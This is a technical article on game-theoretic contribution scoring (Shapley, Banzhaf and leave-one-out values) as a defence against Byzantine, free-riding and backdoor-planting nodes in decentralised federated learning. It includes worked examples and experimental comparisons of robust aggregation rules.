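# Game-theoretic contribution weighting as a defence in decentralised federated learning

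## Decentralised federated learning and its malicious participants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners, such as phone users or hospitals. In its decentralised form, the participants, or nodes, exchange models directly with one another, and no central server collects the results or screens out bad ones. Contribution weighting defends these networks by scoring each node on how much its work improves the model, usually with methods from cooperative game theory. The score determines how much influence or pay the node gets.

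### Training with and without a server

The original design has a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind, whose messages and photographs make good training data but are often too private to upload. In each round the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back:

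$$\theta^{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{t+1}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $n_k$ the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ the total across all clients, so a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. The data are usually heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). For example, one user's photographs do not resemble a random sample of all users' photographs.

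Weighting by $n_k$ requires trusting each client to report its own count accurately. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, uses an unweighted average instead because nobody can verify the counts. Even when the counts are accurate, weighting by size alone cannot distinguish a client that pads its dataset with duplicates from the other clients. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates such a client, which copies a handful of examples until its dataset is as large as the group's average.

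The server is the other weak point. *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the server is usually removed because training stops if it crashes and the model is compromised if an intruder takes it over. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that the server becomes a bottleneck as the number of clients grows, and that every client has to trust it.

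Without a server, each node has a set of neighbours with which it exchanges models. A round then runs as follows. The node trains its current model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and averages:

$$\theta_i^{t+1}=a_{ii}\,\theta_i^{t+1/2}+\sum_{j\in N_i}a_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

The superscript $t+1/2$ marks a model after local training and before averaging, and $N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours. The aggregation weights $a_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one for each node. Fang and colleagues, for instance, give half the weight to a node's own model, so under plain averaging each of ten neighbours gets 0.05. Some systems exchange whole models and others exchange only updates, which are the changes from local training, but the weights are used the same way in both. When training ends, every node has its own model, and if training went well, these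 models are close to one another.

In the ordinary scheme, the weights depend on the shape of the network and stay fixed throughout training, whatever the participants send. An attacker can exploit this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the output is a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, a single malicious participant can make it equal any vector. For example, if a node averages five numbers equally and the four honest ones are all 1, a malicious sender can make the average −10 by sending −54. Blanchard and colleagues mention in passing that setting the attacker's weight to zero would solve the problem. This requires identifying the attacker, and a contribution score is one way of trying to do so.

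### Who takes part, and what they send

A Byzantine node may send anything, even if doing so harms the node itself. The term comes from distributed computing and covers broken hardware as well as sabotage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that such machines may have complete knowledge of the system and may collude. They also point out that moderate false values, which are hard to spot, can do serious damage. Because the defender assumes nothing about a Byzantine node's motive, a defence that works against Byzantine nodes also works against every other kind of participant.

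A strategic node deviates from the protocol only when doing so raises its own net reward. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, study two motives for deviating in networks without a server. A node may multiply its gradient (the direction and size of its training step) by a factor $a>1$ to make the shared model fit its own data better, or it may add noise to spoil the models of neighbours it competes with. For a simple task in which $N$ nodes estimate a common mean, they prove that amplifying the gradient multiplies the cheating node's own squared error by $\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2$ in the long run. With ten nodes and $a=11$, that error falls to a quarter, while the average error across the network rises.

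Free-riders want the finished model, or the reward for taking part, without doing the training. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes the usual ways they fake an update: they return the model they just received, return it with a little noise added, or subtract two successive models and submit the difference as new work. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders that have no data to train on from those that have data but withhold it. Those that withhold data are strategic nodes.

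Free-riders can also change their behaviour midway. In server-based experiments, Nakamura let 30 per cent of clients train honestly for two rounds and then switch to faking. An existing detector that adds up evidence over all rounds scored an F1 of only about 0.2 against noisy copies of past progress on the MNIST handwritten digits, when all clients had similar data. (F1 combines missed cheats and false alarms into one score, with 1 being perfect.) The same detector scored about 0.93 when it used evidence from the current round alone. Evidence from the honest rounds had masked the later fakes, and any scheme that lets nodes build up credit may have the same weakness.

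Finally, some honest nodes send updates that look wrong. *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts clients with low-quality data, data from a shifted distribution, or an unreliable connection as abnormal. These clients follow the protocol in good faith. Some do make the model worse, and it is reasonable to give them a lower weight. Others are among the most valuable members of the network. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) calls a client that holds rare but informative classes a "Maverick". It tests detectors on a group containing one Maverick and one free-rider, because a detector that simply punishes outliers would penalise the Maverick instead of the free-rider.

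Malicious participants can mount untargeted attacks, which lower the model's overall accuracy, or targeted attacks, which change its output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The standard example of a targeted attack is the backdoor. Attackers can corrupt the training data, for example by swapping labels, or alter the model directly before sending it.

A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary examples unchanged, so a score that measures only that accuracy could miss it. One of the defences that Fang and colleagues tested was FLTrust, under which a node accepts only models that point in broadly the same direction as its own and rescales them to the size of its own. Under a backdoor attack on MNIST, the highest error rate among honest nodes was 10 per cent, the same as with no attack, but at least one honest node's model gave 73 per cent of the targeted test images the label that the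 attacker wanted.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Before contribution scores, the standard defence was robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a limited number of bad ones cannot change the result much. The classic rules date from 2017 and 2018 and are still the baselines for newer defences.

Yin and colleagues analysed two robust aggregation rules. The coordinate-wise median sets each model parameter to the middle of the values received. The trimmed mean discards, for each parameter, a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest.

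*Fall of Empires* (2019) illustrates what such rules achieve with a five-number example. Three honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious ones are −4 and −2. The plain average of all five is −1.14. The median, −0.1, is much closer to the honest mean but has the wrong sign, which in training means a step that increases the loss. If the trimmed mean removes one value from each end, −2 remains and the result is about −0.67; removing two from each end leaves only the median. The median is an honest participant's value, but the attackers changed which honest value was in the middle.

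Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Given $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, it sums the squared distances from each update to the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, and keeps the update with the smallest sum. If the sum included every distance, one attacker could send an enormous update to shift the group's centre, and an accomplice could send an update at the new centre that Krum would select. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so two Byzantine senders call for at least seven updates. It also requires the honest updates to be fairly similar.

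Krum keeps one update and discards the rest. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, though it was not proved robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also set a limit for every rule of this type, measured as the worst-case squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. When $f$ of $n$ updates are Byzantine, no rule can guarantee a ratio below $f/(n-2f)$. For ten updates, that is 0.125 with one Byzantine sender and 2 with four, and with five no guarantee exists. Because the ratio is relative to the honest variance, the error that the bound permits grows as the honest nodes' data become more heterogeneous, even when the rule works as designed.

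### What a node loses with the server

Unlike a central server, which sees every update in the round, a node sees only the updates its neighbours send. It also does not know how many of those neighbours are Byzantine, or which ones, and *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) includes this limitation in its problem statement. An honest majority across the network therefore does not guarantee one among a given node's neighbours. Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, consider attackers who gather around a chosen node until they make up more than half of its neighbours, at which point the median and similar aggregation rules can no longer be relied on.

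A malicious participant also has more influence on its neighbours than it would have on a central server. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, put a participant's influence at $1/n$ when a server averages $n$ updates and at $1/|N_i|$ when node $i$ averages its neighbours' updates. In a system of 100 participants, each would have 1 per cent influence on the server's average, but 20 per cent on the average of a node with five neighbours. Adding connections reduces the difference, but if every node is connected to every other, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes.

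Even a fully connected network is less robust than a server-based system, because a malicious node can send different updates to different neighbours. Raynal and colleagues compared a server-based system with a fully connected network of nine nodes, one of them malicious, so that its influence was equal in both. The attacker sent back noisy versions of the updates it had received. It could submit only one such update per round to the server, but in the network it could tailor one to each victim, and accuracy fell further. They conclude that decentralised learning can never be the more robust of the two. Their argument is hard to refute where malicious participants are concerned, although it assumes an honest server, which decentralised designs set out to avoid relying on.

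Conflicting messages also leave honest nodes with different sets of updates, so two nodes that apply the same rule can reach different answers. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, therefore add several sub-rounds of messages in which the nodes bring their results close together before moving on. Sparse networks carry a further risk because the honest nodes must stay linked to one another without relying on malicious ones. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that existing robust methods rely on a highly connected network for this reason.

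Fang and colleagues measured how well the classic rules work when each node applies them to its neighbours' models. Their MNIST network had 20 nodes, each with ten neighbours. Four nodes were malicious, and the data were strongly heterogeneous. The figures are the highest error rates among the honest nodes.

| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Poisoned features | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
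| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the whole system and makes small changes to honest models. The network had only four malicious nodes, so at most four of an honest node's ten neighbours were malicious. The median failed despite this honest majority. Krum did well until the attackers poisoned the features of their training data, when it did no better than plain averaging. Krum and the trimmed mean were also given each node's true share of malicious neighbours, an advantage no real node would have.

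### Updates as a cooperative game

These rules assess an update by its position among the others, whereas a contribution score is meant to measure its effect. The terms used to define such a score come from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how to divide the result. The players are the nodes, and a coalition is any subset of them. A utility function assigns each coalition a number, such as how much combining its updates reduces the model's loss (its error on held-out examples). A node's marginal contribution is the change in utility when it joins a given coalition.

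Suppose nodes A and B hold nearly the same records, and only C has examples of a rare class. The updates from A and B are worth 5 each alone and still 5 together, while C's adds 3 whether it is alone or in a coalition. A's marginal contribution is 5 if it joins before B and 0 if it joins after. Comparing the full group with the group minus one node would give A and B nothing, although removing both would reduce the group's value by 5. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a node's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the nodes could join. C scores 3 under either method, however much its update differs from the others. A free-rider that sends back the old model should score close to zero, and an update that damages accuracy should score below zero.

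All of this depends on who measures the utility and with what data. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, prove that when a defence tests how a model behaves, participants who can judge updates more accurately have less to learn from others. A node with ample data can tell good updates from bad but gains little from them. The nodes that most need their neighbours' updates have little data, so they are the least able to check those updates.

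A node's score can be used in two ways. It can serve as the aggregation weight $a_{ij}$, so that a harmful update gets little or no weight, whatever its sender intended. However, a low weight does not punish a free-rider that cares only about the models it receives. The score can also determine a reward, either money or access to a better model, that makes honest work worthwhile for the participant. Rewards can influence strategic nodes and free-riders, but not a Byzantine node that will accept any loss.

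## Choosing what counts as a contribution

The Shapley value divides a total in the same way whatever that total measures. A designer must therefore first decide how to value a coalition's combined update and which data to measure that value on. These choices determine which attacks the defence can detect and which honest nodes it will mistake for attackers. Most of the experiments below use a server, but a node in a decentralised network can apply the same utility functions to the updates its neighbours send.

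### Four utility functions

Let $\theta_S$ be the model that results from averaging the updates of coalition $S$ into the current model. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, give two utilities that rely on a fixed validation dataset. One is accuracy and the other is the negative of the loss:

$$v_{\text{acc}}(S)=\mathrm{acc}(\theta_S),\qquad v_{\text{loss}}(S)=-F_0(\theta_S)$$

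Accuracy scores a coalition by the share of validation examples its model classifies correctly. It requires labelled examples, and it changes in steps. With 500 images, one changed prediction can move accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and an update that changes no prediction scores zero. Accuracy also falls very little when an update destroys performance on a rare class. If that class makes up 1 per cent of the validation images, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

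The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. It needs the same data as accuracy but responds to small improvements, which suits a score computed every round. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, score each update separately by the fall in loss it would cause:

$$s_i=F_0(\theta^t)-F_0(\theta^t-\gamma g_i)$$

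Here $g_i$ is the gradient that participant $i$ sent and $\gamma$ is the step size. With this measure, large gains on easy examples can hide damage to hard ones. As an example, the table compares two possible updates, X and Y, on four validation images. The middle columns give the probability of the correct class, out of two classes.

| Model | Images 1–3 | Image 4 | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
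| Before | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% | 0.583 |
| After update X | 0.90 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.308 |
| After update Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.598 |

Y contributes a lot when measured by accuracy but does slight harm when measured by loss. X contributes nothing by accuracy but a lot by loss. X also worsens the prediction for the one misclassified image, which neither measure shows.

Cosine similarity needs no validation data at all. It compares the direction of a coalition's update $\Delta_S$ with that of the average update $\bar\Delta$:

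$$v_{\cos}(S)=\frac{\langle \Delta_S,\bar\Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta_S\|\,\|\bar\Delta\|}$$

The result runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one, so the measure rewards agreement with the group. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SI-ChainFL* that it misses a harmful update that points the right way but is far too long. Length still affects the average. If four honest nodes each send 1 and an attacker sends −10, the average is −1.2, so the attacker scores 1 and every honest node scores −1. Attackers can also craft updates to raise their similarity scores.

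The Trajectory Shapley Value, which Kuznetsov and Wang introduced in 2026, replaces the average with a trusted reference. In each round the server trains the current model on its validation data, for as many steps as the clients take, and records the resulting update $\Delta_{\text{val}}$. A coalition's utility depends on how close its average update comes to this reference:

$$v^t(S)=\left(1+\frac{\|\Delta_S-\Delta_{\text{val}}\|^2}{\sigma^t}\right)^{-1}$$

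The scaling factor $\sigma^t$ is normally the squared length of the reference update. A coalition that matches the reference is worth 1, one that leaves the model unchanged is worth 0.5, and one that moves it equally far in the opposite direction is worth 0.2. An update in the same direction as the reference but twice as long is also worth 0.5, although its cosine similarity to the reference is 1, the maximum. The server computes each client's Shapley value from these utilities and adds it to the client's total from earlier rounds.

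This utility rewards updates that follow the path training on the validation data would take, which can favour a free-rider. Suppose one client's update is three times as long as the reference, and another client sends zeros. The first update alone has a utility of 0.2, but the average of the two, 1.5 times the reference, has a utility of 0.8. The free-rider's Shapley value is 0.3 and the working client's is 0, because averaging in the zeros reduced the working client's overshoot.

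Kuznetsov and Wang tested the method on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with a validation set of 500 images and 100 clients, of which 20 or 50 were malicious and had systematically wrong labels. Weighting by the Trajectory Shapley Value gave the highest final accuracy in both cases, and with 20 malicious clients it reduced all of their weights to zero. A cosine-based Shapley score gave several malicious clients substantial weight, one of them the largest of any client, and gave many honest clients almost none. Leave-one-out scoring on validation performance did much better than cosine similarity and kept the malicious clients' weights small, though mostly above zero. The experiment is good evidence for using validation data but weaker evidence for the trajectory utility itself, because the comparison did not include a Shapley value computed from ordinary validation loss.

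### How much the choice changes the scores

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, tested whether different performance measures rank contributors in roughly the same order. They used eight small datasets and scored individual training examples instead of whole nodes. They changed only the performance measure, keeping the models, the test data and the sampled joining orders the same, and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

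The correlation between Shapley rankings based on accuracy and those based on loss ranged from −0.59 to 0.67, and it was negative on four of the eight datasets. Correlations between accuracy and F1 rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.95, even though both metrics count right and wrong predictions. Tamine and colleagues also tried the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight. It brought the accuracy and F1 rankings closer together (0.40 to 0.99), but not the accuracy and loss rankings (−0.53 to 0.38). A node's score covers many examples at once and may be steadier than these results suggest, but a ranking based on accuracy still may not hold when loss is used instead.

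Rescaling a single measure causes a similar problem. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, observe that any strictly increasing transformation of the loss ranks models identically, so all versions work equally well for picking the best model, but the contribution scores change. Suppose node A alone is worth 1, B alone is worth 2, and both together are worth 2. A's Shapley value is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, so A gets a quarter of the total. Squaring the utilities gives 1, 4 and 4, which keeps the coalitions in the same order but cuts A's share to an eighth, halving A's part of the budget if the scores determine pay.

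### Whose data to measure on

With a shared test set, every node that receives the same updates computes the same scores, so nodes can check one another's results. But someone has to assemble the set, and it has to represent data that the participants joined federated learning to keep private. Molodtsov and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect the server to hold a representative sample of every device's data. Public data can sometimes be used instead. In an experiment on heart recordings from five hospitals, Molodtsov and colleagues judged updates on 100 recordings from a separate public collection. However, an attacker can train on a public set and score well without contributing anything useful.

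An appointed validator can keep its data secret. Zhao and colleagues designed such a system for railway stations and weather stations that jointly predict passenger numbers. Validator nodes measure how much each participant improves the shared model, assess the quality and diversity of the participant's data, and agree through a blockchain on which updates to include. The other nodes have to trust the validators, and how validators are chosen matters as much as the utility function. The system selects them randomly but takes Shapley scores into account, so a node that has built up a high score may be chosen to judge others.

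The third option is for each node to use its own data, which requires no trust in anyone else. *pFedGame* (Behera and Chakraborty, 2024) does this in a network without a server. A node tests each neighbour's model on its own data and keeps those whose accuracy reaches a set threshold. It averages these, then shifts the balance between that average and its own model in small steps as long as accuracy improves enough. The experiments covered several degrees of heterogeneity but no attackers.

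Scoring updates on a node's own data can work even when most of its neighbours are malicious. The median and Krum define normal behaviour by the majority, so enough attackers can change what counts as normal. A validation score measures the loss each update produces on examples the attackers cannot alter, so adding more attackers does not improve the score of any harmful update. If nine updates raise the loss and a tenth lowers it, the tenth gets all the weight.

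Molodtsov and colleagues' method, BANT, gives weight only to updates that lower the loss on the server's own data. In the hospital experiment, they tested an attack in which 80 per cent of participants sent a reversed and shrunken copy of the average honest gradient. BANT detected atrial fibrillation with an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.83 without an attack. None of the nine existing methods they tested exceeded 0.13 under this attack. A node in a decentralised network is in much the same position as their server, because it too can trust its own data.

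The same independence from the majority harms honest nodes with unusual data. For example, a node might hold images of the digits 0 to 8 and have one neighbour with images of 9. The neighbour's update makes the model more likely to answer "9", which is always wrong for the first node's images, so the loss rises and the update scores zero or below, as sabotage would. That low score is correct if the node needs a model only for the digits it sees, but if the network is supposed to learn all ten, the node has rejected the only neighbour that could teach it the missing one.

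A shared test set reduces this problem only if it contains enough of the rare data. In Kuznetsov and Wang's experiments, many honest clients with heterogeneous data ended up with zero weight, although others kept as much weight as typical clients. Zhao and colleagues add a separate term for rare events to the utility, because a railway needs to predict sudden surges in passengers.

### Why rare data can be indistinguishable from an attack

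Ordinary robust aggregation can discard rare data even when there are no attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows this with 20 workers on a version of MNIST in which each digit was scarcer than the last. With heterogeneous data, plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.9 and the coordinate-wise median 80.4. Karimireddy and colleagues say that accuracies this low correspond to learning only the two or three most common classes.

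They also proved that no algorithm can fully solve the problem from the participants' messages alone. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of participants that are Byzantine, and let $\zeta^2$ be an upper bound on the mean squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their average. For any algorithm, there is a case in which the final model's squared gradient norm, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$ however long training continues.

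The proof compares two situations that the algorithm cannot tell apart. Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$ and there are eight participants. Six report the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x=0$, and two report the loss $x^2/2-2x$, which is lowest at $x=2$. If all eight are honest, the best shared model minimises their average loss, at $x=0.5$. If the two are attackers who made up their loss, the best model for the six honest participants is at $x=0$. The algorithm must give the same answer in both situations, so its answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The squared gradient in that situation is at least 0.0625, which is $\delta\zeta^2/4$ with $\delta=0.25$ and $\zeta=1$.

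The theorem assumes that the goal is to minimise the average loss of all honest participants, so it does not cover a node that only wants a model for its own data. It also assumes that attackers can collude and know everything the others send, that the algorithm has no outside information about who is honest, and that the honest participants' data differ enough to keep their gradients different throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that relaxing this last assumption removes the barrier. If the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, their gradients all approach zero together, and attackers become easier to spot. This requires the differences between honest gradients to be small relative to the average gradient, and smaller still when there are more attackers.

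A trusted validation set relaxes the last assumption. In the example, validation data representing all honest participants would have its lowest loss at 0.5 in one situation and at 0 in the other, which tells the algorithm whether to believe the two outliers. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, work out how good such data must be. They weight each worker by how well its gradient aligns with a trusted gradient $g_0$, less a penalty for length, and assume that this gradient stays close to the true one, $\bar g$:

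$$\|g_0-\bar g\|^2\le \eta_0+\eta_1\|\bar g\|^2,\qquad \eta_1<1$$

Their method also compresses the gradients. Without compression, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta_1}\left(\frac{C}{\gamma T}+2\eta_0+2L\gamma h\right)$$

Here $h$ measures how much the honest workers' data differ, $L$ is the smoothness of the trusted loss, and $C$ depends on the starting point and the share of honest workers. More rounds shrink the first term, and a smaller step size shrinks the last. The only error that training cannot remove comes from $\eta_0$, the mismatch between the trusted data and the honest workers' combined data. The guarantee holds if at least one worker is honest.

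The lower bound therefore does not apply to a trusted validation set that represents everyone's data, but an unrepresentative set replaces one source of error with another. When a node judges on its own data, $\eta_0$ reflects how unusual that node is, so heterogeneity affects the result again. In the eight-participant example, a judge whose data resemble those of the six would settle near $x=0$ whether the other two were attackers or an honest minority, and would be wrong if they were honest.

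Heterogeneity also lowers accuracy in practice. Shestakov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Without an attack, moving from evenly distributed data to their most heterogeneous split lowered accuracy from 0.910 to 0.842. When 70 per cent of clients sent reversed honest gradients, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.827 to 0.669, more than twice the loss. Alignment with trusted data can also fail when the data are evenly distributed. Accuracy was only 0.539 when 60 per cent of clients sent the honest average with a small, consistent shift.

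### Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

Even a representative validation set cannot reveal a backdoor if none of its examples contain the trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. If a backdoored update and an honest one lead to the same predictions on the validation data in every coalition, they have the same Shapley value. An attacker who trains properly on real data and adds a backdoor can earn a high score, because the update improves the model on ordinary inputs.

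Switching from accuracy to loss helps only if the backdoor slightly changes the predicted probabilities on clean images. The Trajectory Shapley Value compares parameters instead of predictions, so a backdoor moves the update away from the reference, but perhaps not by much. If an otherwise perfect update deviates by a tenth of the reference's length, its utility falls from 1 to 0.99. An honest update from a node with unusual data can easily be further from the reference.

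Adding triggered images to the validation set would expose the backdoor, but the defender would have to guess the trigger. Heterogeneous data make detection harder, since attackers can target rare inputs that few honest nodes hold. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as an open problem and restrict their work to overall accuracy. A designer worried about backdoors needs a separate defence, however carefully the scores are computed.

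### Scoring on other qualities

Some other qualities can be measured directly and scored in the same way as accuracy. In February 2026, Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored clients on how much they added to four properties of the shared model. Besides accuracy, these were:

- fairness, which is 1 minus the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome;
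- reliability, the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input;
- resilience, the share of correctly classified examples that an attacker cannot flip by making small, deliberate changes to the input.

Pejo trained models on census records, images and film reviews, with either 4 or 20 clients whose data was either similar or heterogeneous. Each experiment was repeated five times. Pejo used both leave-one-out scores and an approximation of the Shapley value. Training lasted ten rounds, but Pejo excluded the first from the scores because its large improvement would have outweighed those of the later rounds. The film reviews had no fairness score because they lacked group information.

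Pejo ranked clients by their Shapley scores for accuracy and compared that ranking with the ranking for each of the other qualities. Of the 32 rank correlations, 21 were between −0.1 and 0.1. The strongest was −0.39, between accuracy and resilience, for four clients with heterogeneous image data. In the image experiments, training raised accuracy while reliability and resilience fell sharply, so some clients that improved accuracy may have harmed the other two. Pejo concludes that the qualities are largely independent and that no single measure is enough.

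The conclusion is plausible, but the correlations support it less strongly than they appear to. All 11 of the larger ones came from the runs with four clients, where swapping two clients can change a correlation greatly. With 20 clients, none was larger than 0.08 in either direction. That could mean the qualities are independent, but noisy scores would produce the same result, and clients with similar data have no real ranking to recover. None of the clients was malicious, so the study does not establish whether a resilience score would catch an attacker. Its resilience test also alters inputs after training, so it does not test for backdoors.

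Combining several qualities is straightforward because the Shapley value is linear. If the utility is 70 per cent accuracy and 30 per cent fairness, a node's score is 70 per cent of its accuracy score plus 30 per cent of its fairness score. A designer can compute the two scores separately and see how much each adds to a node's total. The percentages are a policy decision and cannot be derived from the mathematics.

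### What to write down before scoring

Anyone who chooses the utility after seeing the scores can pick the version that favours a particular node. The designer should therefore fix the following before the first round:

1. Whether the aim is one model for the whole network or a separate model for each node. This decides whether a neighbour's unfamiliar data are valuable or irrelevant.
2. The exact utility formula, including its scale and the relative cost of different errors. In medical diagnosis, for example, a missed illness and a false alarm rarely cost the same.
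3. Who supplies the validation data, who may see them, and how many examples each class has. With only five examples of a class, accuracy on that class moves in steps of 20 percentage points.
4. The baseline that counts as zero contribution, such as the model a node held before training began.
5. The weight of any quality besides accuracy, and the test that measures it.
6. Which kinds of harm the utility cannot detect, and which other defence is responsible for each.

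## Computing each neighbour's score

A utility function assigns a value to any combination, or coalition, of neighbours' updates. The node must then divide that value among the neighbours that sent them. The usual rules all compare the value of coalitions with and without a given update, but they weight these comparisons differently.

### Shapley, leave-one-out and Banzhaf

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ updates that a node has received, and let $v(S)$ be the utility of averaging the updates in coalition $S$ into the node's model. The node measures utility from its model with nothing added, so $v(\varnothing)=0$. The Shapley value of update $i$ is a weighted sum over every coalition that $i$ could join:

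$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Averaging over the orders themselves gives the same result:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ orders, and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of updates that come before $i$ in $\pi$. The subset form suits exact calculation because it lists each coalition once. To estimate the score, a node can use the order form and average over a random sample of orders.

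Suppose a node has received three updates and the third is malicious. The node tests every coalition and records the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Coalition | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 6 | 4 | −5 | 8 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Updates 1 and 2 overlap, because together they add 8 points although their separate gains sum to 10. Update 3 costs 5 points alone but only 3 when both honest updates are already in. The marginal contributions in the six possible orders are:

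| Joining order | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 | −4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 3 | −5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Shapley value | 35/6 ≈ 5.83 | 20/6 ≈ 3.33 | −25/6 ≈ −4.17 |

The leave-one-out score keeps only the comparison in which all the other updates have already joined:

$$\phi_i^{\text{loo}}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

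Leave-one-out scoring gives 6, 3 and −3 in the example. It takes only $n+1$ evaluations, and *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) lists it among the approximations to the Shapley value. It gives duplicates no credit, as the example of two nodes with nearly the same records showed. Two attackers that duplicate each other's damage can therefore both receive a score of zero rather than a negative score.

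The Banzhaf value averages over all coalitions equally:

$$\phi_i^{\text{banz}}=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

For update 3, the four comparisons are −5, −4, −5 and −3, which average −4.25. The averages for updates 1 and 2 are 5.75 and 3.25. All three rules rank the updates in the same order here, but a cut-off chosen for one rule does not carry over to another. A node that rejects anything below −4 would reject update 3 under the Shapley or Banzhaf value and keep it under leave-one-out.

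The reason to use the Banzhaf value is that it tolerates noise, which matters because scores can change from one training run to the next. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, consider two contributors whose average effects differ by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size. They define the safety margin as the smallest total error in the measured utilities that could reverse the two contributors' ranking. The margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out and $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ for the Banzhaf value, the largest possible for any rule of this family. With ten updates, the margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, about $5.8\tau$ for the Shapley value and $16\tau$ for the Banzhaf value. With three updates, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins are identical, so the Banzhaf value's advantage over the Shapley value matters only for nodes with many neighbours.

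### What the axioms guarantee a defender

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity axioms together. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy all but efficiency.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to $v(N)$. In the example, the Shapley values sum to 5, the Banzhaf values to 4.75 and the leave-one-out scores to 6. A scheme that pays by score needs this property to spend exactly its budget. A defence that only ranks updates does not need it, as Wang and Jia point out, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Efficiency also means that an attacker's presence can raise an honest node's score. Updates 1 and 2 together score 9.17, although they would add only 8 points if the attacker were absent, because they get credit for limiting the damage.

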